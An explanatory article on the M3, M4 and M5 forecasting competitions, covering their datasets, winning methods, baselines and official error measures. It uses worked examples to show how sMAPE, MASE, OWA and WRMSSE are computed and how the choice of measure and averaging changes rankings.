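# The M3, M4 and M5 forecasting competitions as benchmarks: how rankings depend on the error measure and the data

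## The three competitions and their winners

The M competitions are public forecasting contests in which the organisers collect a large set of time series (measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a country's quarterly output or a shop's daily sales), hold back the last stretch of each one, and ask entrants to predict it. They are named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who has led them since the first, which he and eight co-authors reported in 1982. Anyone can download the data from M3 (2000), M4 (2018) and M5 (2020), and researchers now routinely test new methods on them. Their papers often claim that a method "beats the M4 winner". Literally, this means only that its forecasts had a lower average error, by one formula, over M4's 100,000 series than those that Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, submitted in the spring of 2018. To judge what else the claim shows,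 a reader needs to know something about those series, the competing entries and the error formula used to rank them.

### Terms and baselines

Entrants see the training data and forecast the test period, the later part of each series that the organisers withhold. The length of the test period is the forecast horizon. Monthly series in M4 had a horizon of 18, so entrants had to forecast the 18 months after the training data ended. The rankings discussed here are for point forecasts, which give a single number for each future value. M4 also invited ranges, and M5 had a parallel contest for distributions. An error measure converts the differences between forecasts and outcomes into a score.

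Methods also differ in how much data they learn from. A forecaster fits a local method to each series separately, so the forecast for one shop's sales depends only on that shop's past sales. A global method is one model trained on many series together, so patterns it learns from some series can improve its forecasts for others.

A score means little without something to compare it with, so the organisers also run simple reference methods, the baselines. Five of them matter for M4 and M5:

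- Naive repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon.
- Seasonal Naive repeats the last full cycle, for example last week's Monday for every coming Monday.
- Naive 2 removes the seasonal pattern from the series, applies Naive, and puts the pattern back.
- Comb, the main yardstick in M4, averages the forecasts of three versions of exponential smoothing, a running average in which older values count for less: one version without a trend, one with a trend, and one whose trend flattens out.
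- ES_bu, the yardstick in M5, picks an exponential smoothing model automatically for each product in each store and adds up the forecasts from the bottom to get totals (hence "bu", bottom-up).

Suppose a firm's last four quarters were 80, 100, 140 and 88, and its quarters have typically been 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8 times the average. Naive forecasts 88 for every quarter of next year. Seasonal Naive forecasts 80, 100, 140 and 88. Naive 2 divides the last value by its seasonal factor, 88 / 0.8 = 110, and multiplies 110 by each factor to get 88, 110, 154 and 88, so the unusually good fourth quarter raises the forecasts for the whole year.

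In M4 the organisers made this seasonal adjustment only where a statistical test found seasonality at the 10% level. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, showed that the test finds seasonality too often because it assumes that neighbouring values are otherwise unrelated, whereas in most of these series they are closely related. Naive 2 therefore puts a seasonal pattern into some series that have none, which makes it slightly easier to beat.

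### M3 and M4

| | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Results published 2000 | 1 January to 31 May 2018 | 3 March to 30 June 2020 |
| Series | 3,003 | 100,000 | 42,840 |
| Kind | Business, economic, financial, demographic | The same, on a larger scale | Walmart unit sales |
| Frequency | Yearly, quarterly, monthly, other | Yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly, daily, hourly | Daily |
| Horizon | 6, 8, 18 and 8 periods | 6, 8, 18, 13, 14 and 48 periods | 28 days |
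| Field | 24 methods | 61 methods, baselines included | 5,507 teams |
| Official error measure | Several, with sMAPE the most prominent | OWA | WRMSSE |
| Winner | Theta | Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | An average of LightGBM models |

The organisers of M3 wanted to repeat the first two competitions with more series and more methods, and particularly to attract researchers working on neural networks. The International Institute of Forecasters, which distributes the data, lists 645 yearly series, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. The largest subject groups are 828 "micro" series, which describe single firms or parts of them, and 731 "macro" series, which describe whole economies.

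The M3 winner, the Theta method, was simpler than many of its rivals. Vassilis Assimakopoulos, who later co-organised M4 and M5, devised it with Kostas Nikolopoulos. It fits a straight line through the series, subtracts half of that trend, forecasts what is left with exponential smoothing, and adds the half-trend back. If sales have climbed by 10 units a year, Theta's forecasts climb by 5. It is a purely local method, fitted to each series separately. Castle and colleagues note that many later papers used it as a benchmark.

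M4 was more than thirty times as large as M3. Castle and colleagues count 23,000 yearly series, 24,000 quarterly, 48,000 monthly, 359 weekly, 4,227 daily and 414 hourly. The first three groups make up 95% of the total, so they dominate any unweighted average, and a method could do badly on every hourly series with little effect on its overall score. The training data range from 13 observations for the shortest yearly series to 9,919 for the longest daily one. Entrants were not told what a series measured or which years it covered, so they could not apply expert knowledge of the subject and it was hard to use one series to predict another.

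According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the official score for point forecasts was OWA, which combines two error measures, and the withheld values were released on 4 July 2018. Anyone who has built a method since then could have seen them. The title of the official results paper, *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), refers to 61 methods, but SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) gives the number of competitors as 49. The other methods were the organisers' own baselines and reference methods.

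Smyl's winning entry combined a local part with a global one. The local part is a set of exponential smoothing equations, with separate settings for each series, that track its level and seasonal pattern. The global part is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step. It learns from many series at once and supplies the trend, which need not be a straight line. Smyl (2020) credits the network with the "cross-learning" between series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, his sMAPE, one of the two measures that make up OWA, was close to 10% better than Comb's.

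Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The six entries that relied on machine learning alone were all less accurate than Comb, and only one of them beat Naive 2. The runner-up used a machine-learning algorithm to weight several standard statistical forecasts. The organisers later acknowledged that a much simpler entry, the median of four statistical methods, was about as accurate as the top two. Beating the M4 winner on these data is therefore a real achievement, but the winner was not much more accurate than all the other entries.

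### M5

In M5, entrants forecast daily unit sales at one company, Walmart, rather than a mixed collection of series. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes data on 3,049 products in 10 stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, over 1,969 days from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. The products fall into three categories (foods, household goods and hobbies) and seven departments. For the first time in an M competition, entrants also received information other than past sales: the weekly price of each product in each store, a calendar of sporting, cultural, national and religious events, and the days on which each state's stores accepted SNAP food benefits.

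The basic M5 data consist of 30,490 sales series, one for each product in each of 10 stores. Many of these are intermittent, with long runs of zeros. The organisers also summed the same sales in 11 other ways, which gives 12 aggregation levels including the original series.

| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grand total | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
| 3 | Store | 10 |
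| 4 | Category | 3 |
| 5 | Department | 7 |
| 6 | State and category | 9 |
| 7 | State and department | 21 |
| 8 | Store and category | 30 |
| 9 | Store and department | 70 |
| 10 | Product | 3,049 |
| 11 | Product and state | 9,147 |
| 12 | Product and store | 30,490 |

Levels 1 to 9 contain only 154 series in total; the other 42,686 each cover a single product. Teams submitted forecasts only for level 12, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for the other levels, so the forecasts were always consistent across levels.

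Kaggle, an online platform for data science contests, hosted M5 in two phases. In the first, teams trained on days 1 to 1,913 and forecast a 28-day validation period, days 1,914 to 1,941. Until the end of May 2020 they could submit up to five times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. On 1 June the organisers released the actual sales for the validation period. Teams then had until the end of the month to forecast the test period, days 1,942 to 1,969, without feedback, and only one submission per team counted.

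The field was weaker than its size of 5,507 teams suggests. More than half of them, 2,939, submitted only during the validation phase. Only 48.4% of all teams beat Naive, 35.8% beat seasonal Naive, and 7.5% (415 teams) beat ES_bu. At some point, 672 teams had submitted a set of forecasts that would have beaten ES_bu, so at least 257 of them chose a worse set as their final submission. The organisers suspect that misleading validation scores were to blame.

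YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won the M5 competition. He used LightGBM, a program that builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. He trained one model per store (10), one per store and category (30) and one per store and department (70), each in two versions, for a total of 220 models. One version used its own forecasts for the first days as inputs for later days, and the other did not. Six models apply to any given product in a given store, and his forecast was their plain average. The method is global because each model learned from many series. His error on WRMSSE, a measure that gives more weight to series with higher dollar sales, was 22.4% below that of the benchmark ES_bu. Makridakis and colleagues put the corresponding margins of the M3 and M4 winners at less than 10%. Methods built on LightGBM took four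 of the first five places, and an average of 43 neural networks took third place.

### The finding of 1982

Three very different methods won the three competitions, which used different data and different error measures. The first M competition had already shown that both could affect the rankings. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, with some of the more laborious methods run on a sample of 111. Within that sample, the order of two methods could change with the type of data. Rudolf Lewandowski's forecasting system had a lower average percentage error than Emanuel Parzen's method on micro series (13.7% against 18.4%) but a higher one on macro series (18.2% against 11.2%). These subsets were small, with 33 and 35 series respectively.

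The methods' performance also varied with the error measure, sometimes considerably. The 1982 team thought that the right measure depended on the situation and on the person choosing, so they reported five: the mean percentage error, the mean squared error, the median percentage error, the average rank, and how often one method beat another. The mean squared error was the least stable. By that measure, Automatic AEP was among the best methods on all 1,001 series but among the worst on the sample of 111, while its results on the other four measures changed less. Parzen's method and Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, which tracks a trend and a seasonal pattern, were more consistent than the rest across most of the measures.

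## How the official scores are computed

The organisers of the 1982 competition reported five error measures, and the M3 organisers also used several. M4 and M5 awarded prizes, so each ranked its entrants by a single number. The scorer compares the forecasts for each series with the outcomes, scales the errors so they are comparable across series, and averages over the series. Each step can be done in more than one way, and several published papers give a formula that differs from the official one.

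In the formulas below, *y*ₜ is the actual value in period *t*, *ŷ*ₜ is its forecast, and *e*ₜ = *y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ is the error. The training data contain *n* values and the forecast horizon is *h*, so the test period runs from *n* + 1 to *n* + *h*.

### sMAPE and MASE

sMAPE expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the actual value and the forecast, and then takes the mean over the test period:

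$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200\%}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\frac{|e_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}$$

The formula has 200% instead of 100% because it divides the error by the sum of the actual value and the forecast, which is twice their average. If the actual value is 82 and the forecast is 88, the error of 6 is 7.1% of their average, 85.

MASE divides the mean absolute error by a scale that comes from the training data:

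$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{h\,Q}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|e_t|, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=1}^{n-m}|y_{t+m}-y_t|$$

The scale *Q* is the average error, over the training data, of forecasting each value by repeating the one *m* periods earlier. In M4, *m* was 12 for monthly series, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly, and 1 for yearly, weekly and daily series. Entrants did not know these values during the competition, and Castle and colleagues learned them only after it ended.

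The firm from the previous section had sales of 80, 100, 140 and 88 in its last four quarters. Suppose they were 72, 90, 126 and 72 in the same quarters a year earlier. The year-on-year changes are 8, 10, 14 and 16, and their average, 12, is the scale. If next year's sales are 82, 104, 146 and 84, the Naive 2 forecasts of 88, 110, 154 and 88 miss by 6, 6, 8 and 4, an average of 6. Their MASE is 6 / 12 = 0.5, and their sMAPE is 5.7%.

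*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006), which proposed MASE, scaled errors by the average absolute change from one observation to the next, even for seasonal data. For the firm that average is 32.6, because sales swing widely between quarters, and the same forecasts get a MASE of 0.18 instead of 0.5. In a series with no seasonal pattern, the original scale is usually smaller and the MASE higher, because values a year apart tend to differ more than neighbouring values do. The choice of scale affects 72,414 of M4's series, but not the 27,586 yearly, weekly and daily ones, where *m* is 1.

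Some papers print the wrong version of the formula. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, print the last-value formula in an article about M4. *WindowMixer* (2024), which presents a neural network for forecasting, gives a formula that computes the scale over the forecast horizon instead of the training data. For a monthly series, the scale would then be an average of only six changes, all from the test period. This may be a misprint that isn't in the code, but a reader who implemented the printed formula would get different scores.

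The MASE scale is also zero if a series repeats the same values every season. Castle and colleagues set MASE to zero in that case, which treats the series as perfectly forecast. Dropping the series would give a slightly different average.

The versions of sMAPE differ only where values are zero or negative. In the denominator, the M4 formula adds the absolute values of the actual value and the forecast, *Optimal Latent Space Forecasting for Large Collections of Short Time Series* (2021) takes the absolute value of their sum, and the M3 formula uses the sum without absolute values. Hyndman and Koehler pointed out that the M3 version's "absolute" percentage error could therefore be negative. For an actual value of 4 and a forecast of −6, the three versions give 200%, 1,000% and −1,000%. All the observations in M3 and M4 are positive, so the versions disagree there only when a method forecasts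 a negative number.

Zeros would be a much bigger problem in sales data like M5's. If the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast, however small, has an error of 200%. If both are zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The M4 scoring code on Hugging Face replaces a zero denominator with 1, so such a period has an error of zero.

### Averaging, and the OWA of the M4 winner

The M3 organisers gave equal weight to the error of each individual forecast, so a monthly series with 18 forecasts counted three times as much as a yearly series with 6. The M4 organisers first averaged the errors within each series and then gave all 100,000 series equal weight. Under the M3 procedure, the monthly series would have had 68% of the weight in the M4 average instead of 48%.

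OWA then compares both averages with those of Naive 2:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right)$$

All four quantities are averages over the whole set of series. In the official results, Smyl's winning forecasts have an sMAPE of 11.374 and a MASE of 1.536, and Naive 2 has 13.564 and 1.912. So:

- relative sMAPE: 11.374 / 13.564 = 0.839
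- relative MASE: 1.536 / 1.912 = 0.803
- OWA: (0.839 + 0.803) / 2 = 0.821

His errors were therefore about 18% lower than those of Naive 2, on average across the two measures. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) reports that his OWA was 8.6% lower than Comb's, which implies an OWA of about 0.898 for Comb.

The official calculation averages each error measure over all series, then divides once by Naive 2's average. *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) gives both this version and one that divides series by series and then averages the ratios, which it calls series-level OWA. The two can differ enough to change whether a method beats Naive 2. Suppose Naive 2 had sMAPEs of 2% and 20% on two series, and a new method had 4% and 10%. The ratio of the averages is 7 / 11 = 0.64, so the new method looks 36% better. The average of the ratios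 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so it looks 25% worse.

Many papers report M4 scores by frequency, and the overall score has to be built from those with the right weights. Castle and colleagues finished ninth with a method they called Card, and give these scores for it:

| Frequency | Series | *m* | Horizon | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 1 | 6 | 13.91 | 3.26 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 4 | 8 | 10.00 | 1.16 |
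| Monthly | 48,000 | 12 | 18 | 12.78 | 0.93 |
| Weekly | 359 | 1 | 13 | 6.73 | 2.30 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 1 | 14 | 3.05 | 3.28 |
| Hourly | 414 | 24 | 48 | 8.91 | 0.80 |

Weighting each row by its number of series gives an sMAPE of 11.92 and a MASE of 1.62. Dividing each by its Naive 2 total and averaging the two ratios gives an OWA of 0.864. The published figure is 0.865, and the table's rounding to two decimals can account for the difference. A plain average of the six rows would give an sMAPE of 9.23, because the 414 hourly series would count as much as the 48,000 monthly ones. The yearly series contribute almost half of the MASE total, although they are less than a quarter of the data.

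### Getting Naive 2 right

A mistake in computing Naive 2 changes the OWA of every method. *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), a literature review, describes Naive 2 as typically a seasonal naive method, but Seasonal Naive is a different baseline. For the firm above, Seasonal Naive forecasts 80, 100, 140 and 88, misses by 4 on average and has a MASE of 0.33, against 0.5 for Naive 2. A new method with a MASE of 0.4 has an error 20% lower than Naive 2 but 20% higher than Seasonal Naive.

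The real Naive 2 starts with a test for seasonality, which Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Card forecasts for M4*, write out as:

$$R = \frac{n\,r_m^2}{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{m-1} r_j^2}$$

Here *r*ⱼ is the correlation between the series and its own values *j* periods earlier. The benchmark code treats a series as seasonal if *R* is above about 2.71, the 10% cut-off of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It then divides each value by a moving average that spans one full seasonal cycle, averages these ratios for each season, and rescales the averages to get seasonal factors with a mean of 1. Changing the test, for example to correct the excess seasonality that Castle and colleagues found, gives a better baseline, but the resulting OWA is no longer official.

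### RMSSE and WRMSSE

M5 replaced absolute errors with squared ones, because a retailer wants to forecast average sales and squared errors favour forecasts of the average. For each series the score is

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}e_t^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

with *h* = 28 days. The scale is the average squared change from one day to the next, so it ignores the weekly cycle in shop sales.

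Makridakis and colleagues computed the RMSSE's scale only from the day of a product's first sale, because many products went on sale after the data begin. Suppose a product's training data are six days of zeros followed by sales of 2, 0, 1 and 2. From the first sale on, the daily changes are −2, 1 and 1, and their average square is 2. Over all ten days, the average square is only 10 / 9 = 1.11, because the early zeros add five changes of zero. If the mean squared error in the test period is 2, the correct RMSSE is 1.00 and the one based on the whole record is 1.34. When the early zeros fill half the record, including them raises a product's RMSSE by roughly 40%.

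The overall score is a weighted sum over all 42,840 series:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i$$

The weight *w*ᵢ is based on the dollar sales (units times price) of series *i* in the last 28 days of the training data, which are days 1,914 to 1,941 for the test period. Dollar sales add up to the same company total at every aggregation level, so each of the 12 levels gets one twelfth of the weight, divided among its series in proportion to their dollar sales. The single series for total sales therefore has the same weight as all 30,490 product-store series combined, which has a large effect on the ranking.

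A toy case with two levels shows the arithmetic. A shop sells two products. In the last 28 days it sold 100 units of the first at $4 and 50 units of the second at $2, so the products brought in $400 and $100, or 80% and 20% of sales. Suppose a method has an RMSSE of 0.4 on total sales, 0.9 on the first product and 1.2 on the second. Each level has half the weight:

WRMSSE = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.2) = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.68

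A plain average of the three RMSSEs would be 0.83. Weighting the products by units instead of dollars would make their shares 67% and 33% and the score 0.70. The organisers published the weight of every series with their scoring code, so there is no need to rebuild the weights from the price files.

### A score that would not reproduce

The best-known score from M3 is 13.01, the sMAPE of its winner, Theta. Recomputing it from the archived M3 forecasts, by averaging each series over its test period and then averaging over the 3,003 series, gives 12.76. The same recalculation lowers the score of ForecastX, a commercial package, from 13.49 to 13.09, and raises that of one of the three Autobox entries from 15.33 to 15.46. The order of the seven methods checked this way stays the same, but the 0.25 difference in Theta's score is as large as many of the improvements that new papers report.

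The order of averaging probably explains most of the difference. The recalculation weights all series equally, as M4 did, whereas the M3 organisers weighted all forecasts equally. Monthly series make up 48% of M3's series but 69% of its forecasts, while yearly series make up 21% of the series but 10% of the forecasts. The effect can be estimated from Castle and colleagues' own implementation of Theta, which has an sMAPE of 16.72 on the yearly series, 9.24 on the quarterly and 13.91 on the monthly. For the average over all series to be 12.76, the remaining 174 series must have an sMAPE of about 3.9. Weighting the same four numbers by forecasts instead of series gives 13.07, close to the published 13.01. A method that was unusually poor on yearly series would move in the opposite direction, as may have happened to the Autobox entry.

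Averaging cannot explain every discrepancy. On the yearly M3 series alone, the original Theta submission has an sMAPE of 16.97, the version by Castle and colleagues 16.72, and an earlier reimplementation 16.62, because the forecasts themselves differ. Theta uses exponential smoothing, whose results depend on how the program chooses starting values, what limits it puts on the parameters, and what it minimises when fitting them.

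### Checking the scoring code

Before scoring anything new, a researcher should reproduce a published baseline score, preferably using the baseline's stored forecasts instead of re-running the method. Any mismatch must then come from the scoring code or the data files. The forecasting software company Nixtla distributes M4 scoring code that downloads the benchmark forecasts, and its documentation compares the results with the official evaluation.

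Code that scores M4 forecasts correctly gives Naive 2 an sMAPE of 13.564 and a MASE of 1.912. Naive 2's OWA is useless as a check, because code that computes its own Naive 2 averages will always give exactly 1, even if both formulas are wrong. Scoring Smyl's forecasts as well, which should give an OWA of 0.821, tests whether the division is right. For M5, Makridakis and colleagues list the scores of all 24 benchmarks, overall and for each aggregation level, so a researcher can see which level an error comes from.

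Re-running the baseline is a separate test, and how closely the results should match depends on the method. Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, rebuilt methods from M4 in their own Python software. They found no differences for the naive methods, small ones for the statistical methods, and large improvements for the machine-learning methods. A mismatch on Naive 2 therefore points to a mistake, while a small one on exponential smoothing may only reflect a different fitting routine. For the M5 prizes, the organisers counted a method as fully reproducible if a re-run's WRMSSE was within 2% of the original, since many machine-learning methods start from random values.

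The published M4 totals are averages over all 100,000 series, so they can't be used to check a score on only part of the data. For example, *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with the published forecasts of the leading M4 entries on 1,000 monthly series. To compute an OWA on such a sample, a researcher has to average the errors of Naive 2 over the same series, and has to rescore Smyl's forecasts on them before comparing a new method with his.

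## What each error measure rewards

Two researchers can both score the M5 entries correctly and still rank them differently because they used different error measures. The error measure determines which single number is the best forecast of an uncertain outcome, even when there is only one series. It also determines how much each series counts in an average over many series.

### The mean, the median and something lower

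A point forecast summarizes a whole distribution of possible outcomes in one number. Next month's sales, for example, might be 40, 60 or, less probably, 150. Kolassa (2020) argued in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on M4, that no single number is the best summary under every error measure.

The mean of the distribution of outcomes minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one to the absolute error for every outcome below the forecast and subtracts one for every outcome above it, so it reduces the expected absolute error until half of the outcomes lie below the forecast. Squared error grows faster the further the outcome is from the forecast, so a few very large outcomes raise the best forecast.

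MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) divides each absolute error by the actual value and averages the results. The best forecast under MAPE is the median after reweighting every possible outcome *y* by 1/*y*, so an outcome of 10 counts five times as much as an outcome of 50. This forecast is therefore lower than the ordinary median. Gneiting (2009) calls it the (−1)-median in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*.

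Suppose a shop's weekly rice sales average 2 tonnes and follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) calculates the best forecast for this distribution under each error measure: 2 tonnes for squared error, 1.68 for absolute error and 0.69 for percentage error. Even a forecaster who knows the true distribution would therefore minimize MAPE by forecasting about a third of average sales.

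MAPE can favor a forecast below both the mean and the median even when the distribution isn't skewed. *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) cites an example with values spread evenly between 10 and 50. The mean and the median are both 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE, 38% against 44%. Its average absolute error is higher, 11.6 against 10 for the forecast of 30.

When the distribution is symmetric, the same forecast is best under both squared and absolute error. That may be one reason why *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, found only small discrepancies between measures. With skewed outcomes, the choice of measure can put an ignorant forecaster ahead of an expert. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows how volatile each day is and forecasts the true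 mean, the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Statistician who knows the measure in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician and about one eighteenth of her percentage error. If the statistician knows that forecasts will be judged on absolute error, she forecasts the median, which is less than half the mean here, and wins easily. Gneiting concluded that whoever asks for forecasts should either announce the measure beforehand or ask for a specific summary, such as the mean. M5 met this condition, since entrants could look up the scoring rule. Re-scoring the same entries later on absolute error judges them on a target that entrants had no reason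 to aim at.

The same mismatch can arise in training. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes papers that train their new method on absolute errors and all its competitors on squared errors, then compare them on mean absolute error. Transforming the data can have a similar effect. Davydenko and Fildes note that an ordinary least-squares model of the logarithm of sales gives forecasts suited to absolute error when they are converted back. A reader of a benchmark table should therefore check what each method was trained to minimise before concluding that the winner models the data better.

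### When the best forecast is zero

The difference matters most for intermittent series. Suppose a product sells 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units over ten days. The median is 0 and the mean is 1.

| Forecast for every day | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.41 |

Which forecast wins depends on the error measure. Scaling wouldn't change this, because MASE and RMSSE divide both forecasts' errors by the same number. But the shop sold ten units, and if it had followed a forecast of zero, it would have stocked none.

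Ebrahim and colleagues found the same reversal with a modern forecasting model, TimesFM-3. They simulated a product that sells in about 30% of periods, five units at a time on average, and forecast sales 12 periods ahead. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. They then added two much simpler forecasts, zero in every period and the average of past sales. The ranges below cover four lengths of history, with 200 series each.

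| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, its usual forecast (the median) | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine deciles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Average of past sales | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

Forecasting zero gave the lowest MASE at every length. The two TimesFM-3 rows use the same predicted distributions but take a different point forecast from each. The usual forecast does well on MASE and poorly on RMSSE, and the mean of the deciles does the reverse. The simulated sales had no pattern over time, so the past average was hard to beat. Real shop sales have weekly cycles and promotions that a good model could use, so the experiment is better evidence about the measures than about how TimesFM-3 would do on M5.

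The M5 organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, so they chose squared errors. Makridakis and colleagues explain that absolute errors would have given better scores to forecasts close to zero because the data contained so many zeros. The organisers also avoided percentage errors and errors relative to those of a benchmark, because both can involve dividing by zero.

Because RMSSE takes a square root, the mean is not exactly the best forecast. If the horizon were a single day, the root would undo the square and leave the absolute error, for which the median is best. Over 28 days, the best forecast is close to the mean, though a little below it when sales are skewed.

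### The asymmetry of sMAPE

Forecasters devised sMAPE to correct an asymmetry in MAPE. *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog Hyndsight by Rob Hyndman, who co-invented MASE, traces the complaint to Scott Armstrong, who wrote in 1985 that MAPE favours low estimates. In 1993 Makridakis gave an example in which an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100 produce a percentage error of 33%, but swapping the two numbers produces an error of 50%. sMAPE is 40% in both cases because its formula treats the actual value and the forecast alike.

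But a forecaster can't swap the two numbers. The actual value is whatever it turns out to be, and only the forecast can vary. With an actual value of 100:

- a forecast of 150 misses by 50, and the average of the two numbers is 125, so sMAPE is 40%
- a forecast of 50 also misses by 50, but the average is 75, so sMAPE is 66.7%

When the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have a MAPE of 50%. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE* that sMAPE, unlike MAPE, is asymmetric on a percentage scale, because it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount.

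sMAPE is symmetric in ratios, however, so a forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half of it both score 66.7%. The median is therefore the best forecast under sMAPE when outcomes have a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed positive data. For values spread evenly between 10 and 50, the best forecast is about 30.5, against about 22.4 under MAPE. sMAPE removes most of MAPE's downward bias in that case, but no simple rule gives the best forecast for every distribution. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* calls sMAPE "a complete mystery" in this respect and advises against using it. M4's OWA also lacks a clear target, since half of it is sMAPE and the other half is MASE, for which the median is best.

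sMAPE is unusable when the data contain zeros. One of the shortcomings Kolassa (2026) lists in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* is that the error is fixed at 200% when the actual value is zero. If the scoring code counts zero against zero as no error, raising the forecast from 0 to 0.01 for the ten days of sales above increases the sMAPE from 80% to 199%, while a forecast of 1 gives 149%.

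M3 and M4 contain no zeros, but Hyndman still sees little point in sMAPE except for easy comparison with the published M3 results. He notes that researchers don't need it even for that, because they can re-score the archived M3 forecasts with any measure.

### Scaling decides how much each series counts

Scaling can change the ranking even if everyone uses absolute errors, and this effect is separate from whether a measure rewards forecasting the mean or the median. Suppose two methods each forecast one large series and one small one, whose scales (their typical errors in the training data) are 100 and 2.

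| | Error on large series | Error on small series | Average error | Average after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 90 | 3 | 46.5 | (0.90 + 1.50) / 2 = 1.20 |
| Method 2 | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75 |

Method 1 has the lower raw error, and method 2 has the lower scaled error. Dividing by 2 instead of 100 makes each unit of error on the small series count fifty times as much as a unit on the large one. If the series are one company's sales in thousands of dollars, method 1 misses by $93,000 in total and method 2 by $101,000, so the company should prefer method 1. If the series come from unrelated organisations and the question is which method is usually better, the scaled errors are more useful, because there is no reason to give more weight to series with larger numbers.

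Under MASE, series that varied little in training get the most weight per unit of error. Davydenko and Fildes warn that short series sometimes have very small scales, which produce extreme scores. If a nearly flat series starts to move in the test period and gets a MASE of 20, it adds as much to the average as 20 series with a MASE of 1.

MASE also depends on the forecast horizon. M4 scales both yearly and monthly series by their average change over one year, but the yearly forecasts reach six years ahead and the monthly ones only 18 months. Scores well above 1 are therefore normal for yearly series, which helps explain why Card, the method of Castle and colleagues, had a much higher MASE on them than on the monthly series.

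Davydenko and Fildes also object to using an ordinary average of scaled errors. As in the series-level OWA example, ratios of 0.5 and 2 to the benchmark's error average 1.25, so the benchmark looks better. If the other method becomes the benchmark, the average is still 1.25, so that method looks better. They recommend the geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root. It equals 1 in both cases. However, a single series with an error of exactly zero makes the whole geometric mean zero.

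RMSSE uses the same kind of scale, so without weights a product selling a few cents' worth a day would count as much as a bestseller. The M5 organisers added dollar weights to find methods that forecast the most valuable series well.

### Forecasts that have to add up

The M5 forecasts for higher levels were sums of the forecasts for single products. Means can be added this way, but medians usually can't. Suppose a store stocks 100 products that sell independently, each following the ten-day pattern above. The median for every product is 0, so a forecast of 0 has the lowest absolute error for each one. These forecasts add up to 0 for the store, but it sells about 100 units on a typical day.

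*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* makes the general argument. "Coherent" forecasts are ones whose lower levels add up to the higher levels. Squared error, including weighted sums of squared errors, is the only common measure whose best forecasts are always coherent, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The paper takes two products that both have the gamma distribution described earlier:

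| Measure | Best forecasts for the two products, added up | Best forecast for their total |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| Percentage error | 1.39 | 2.67 |

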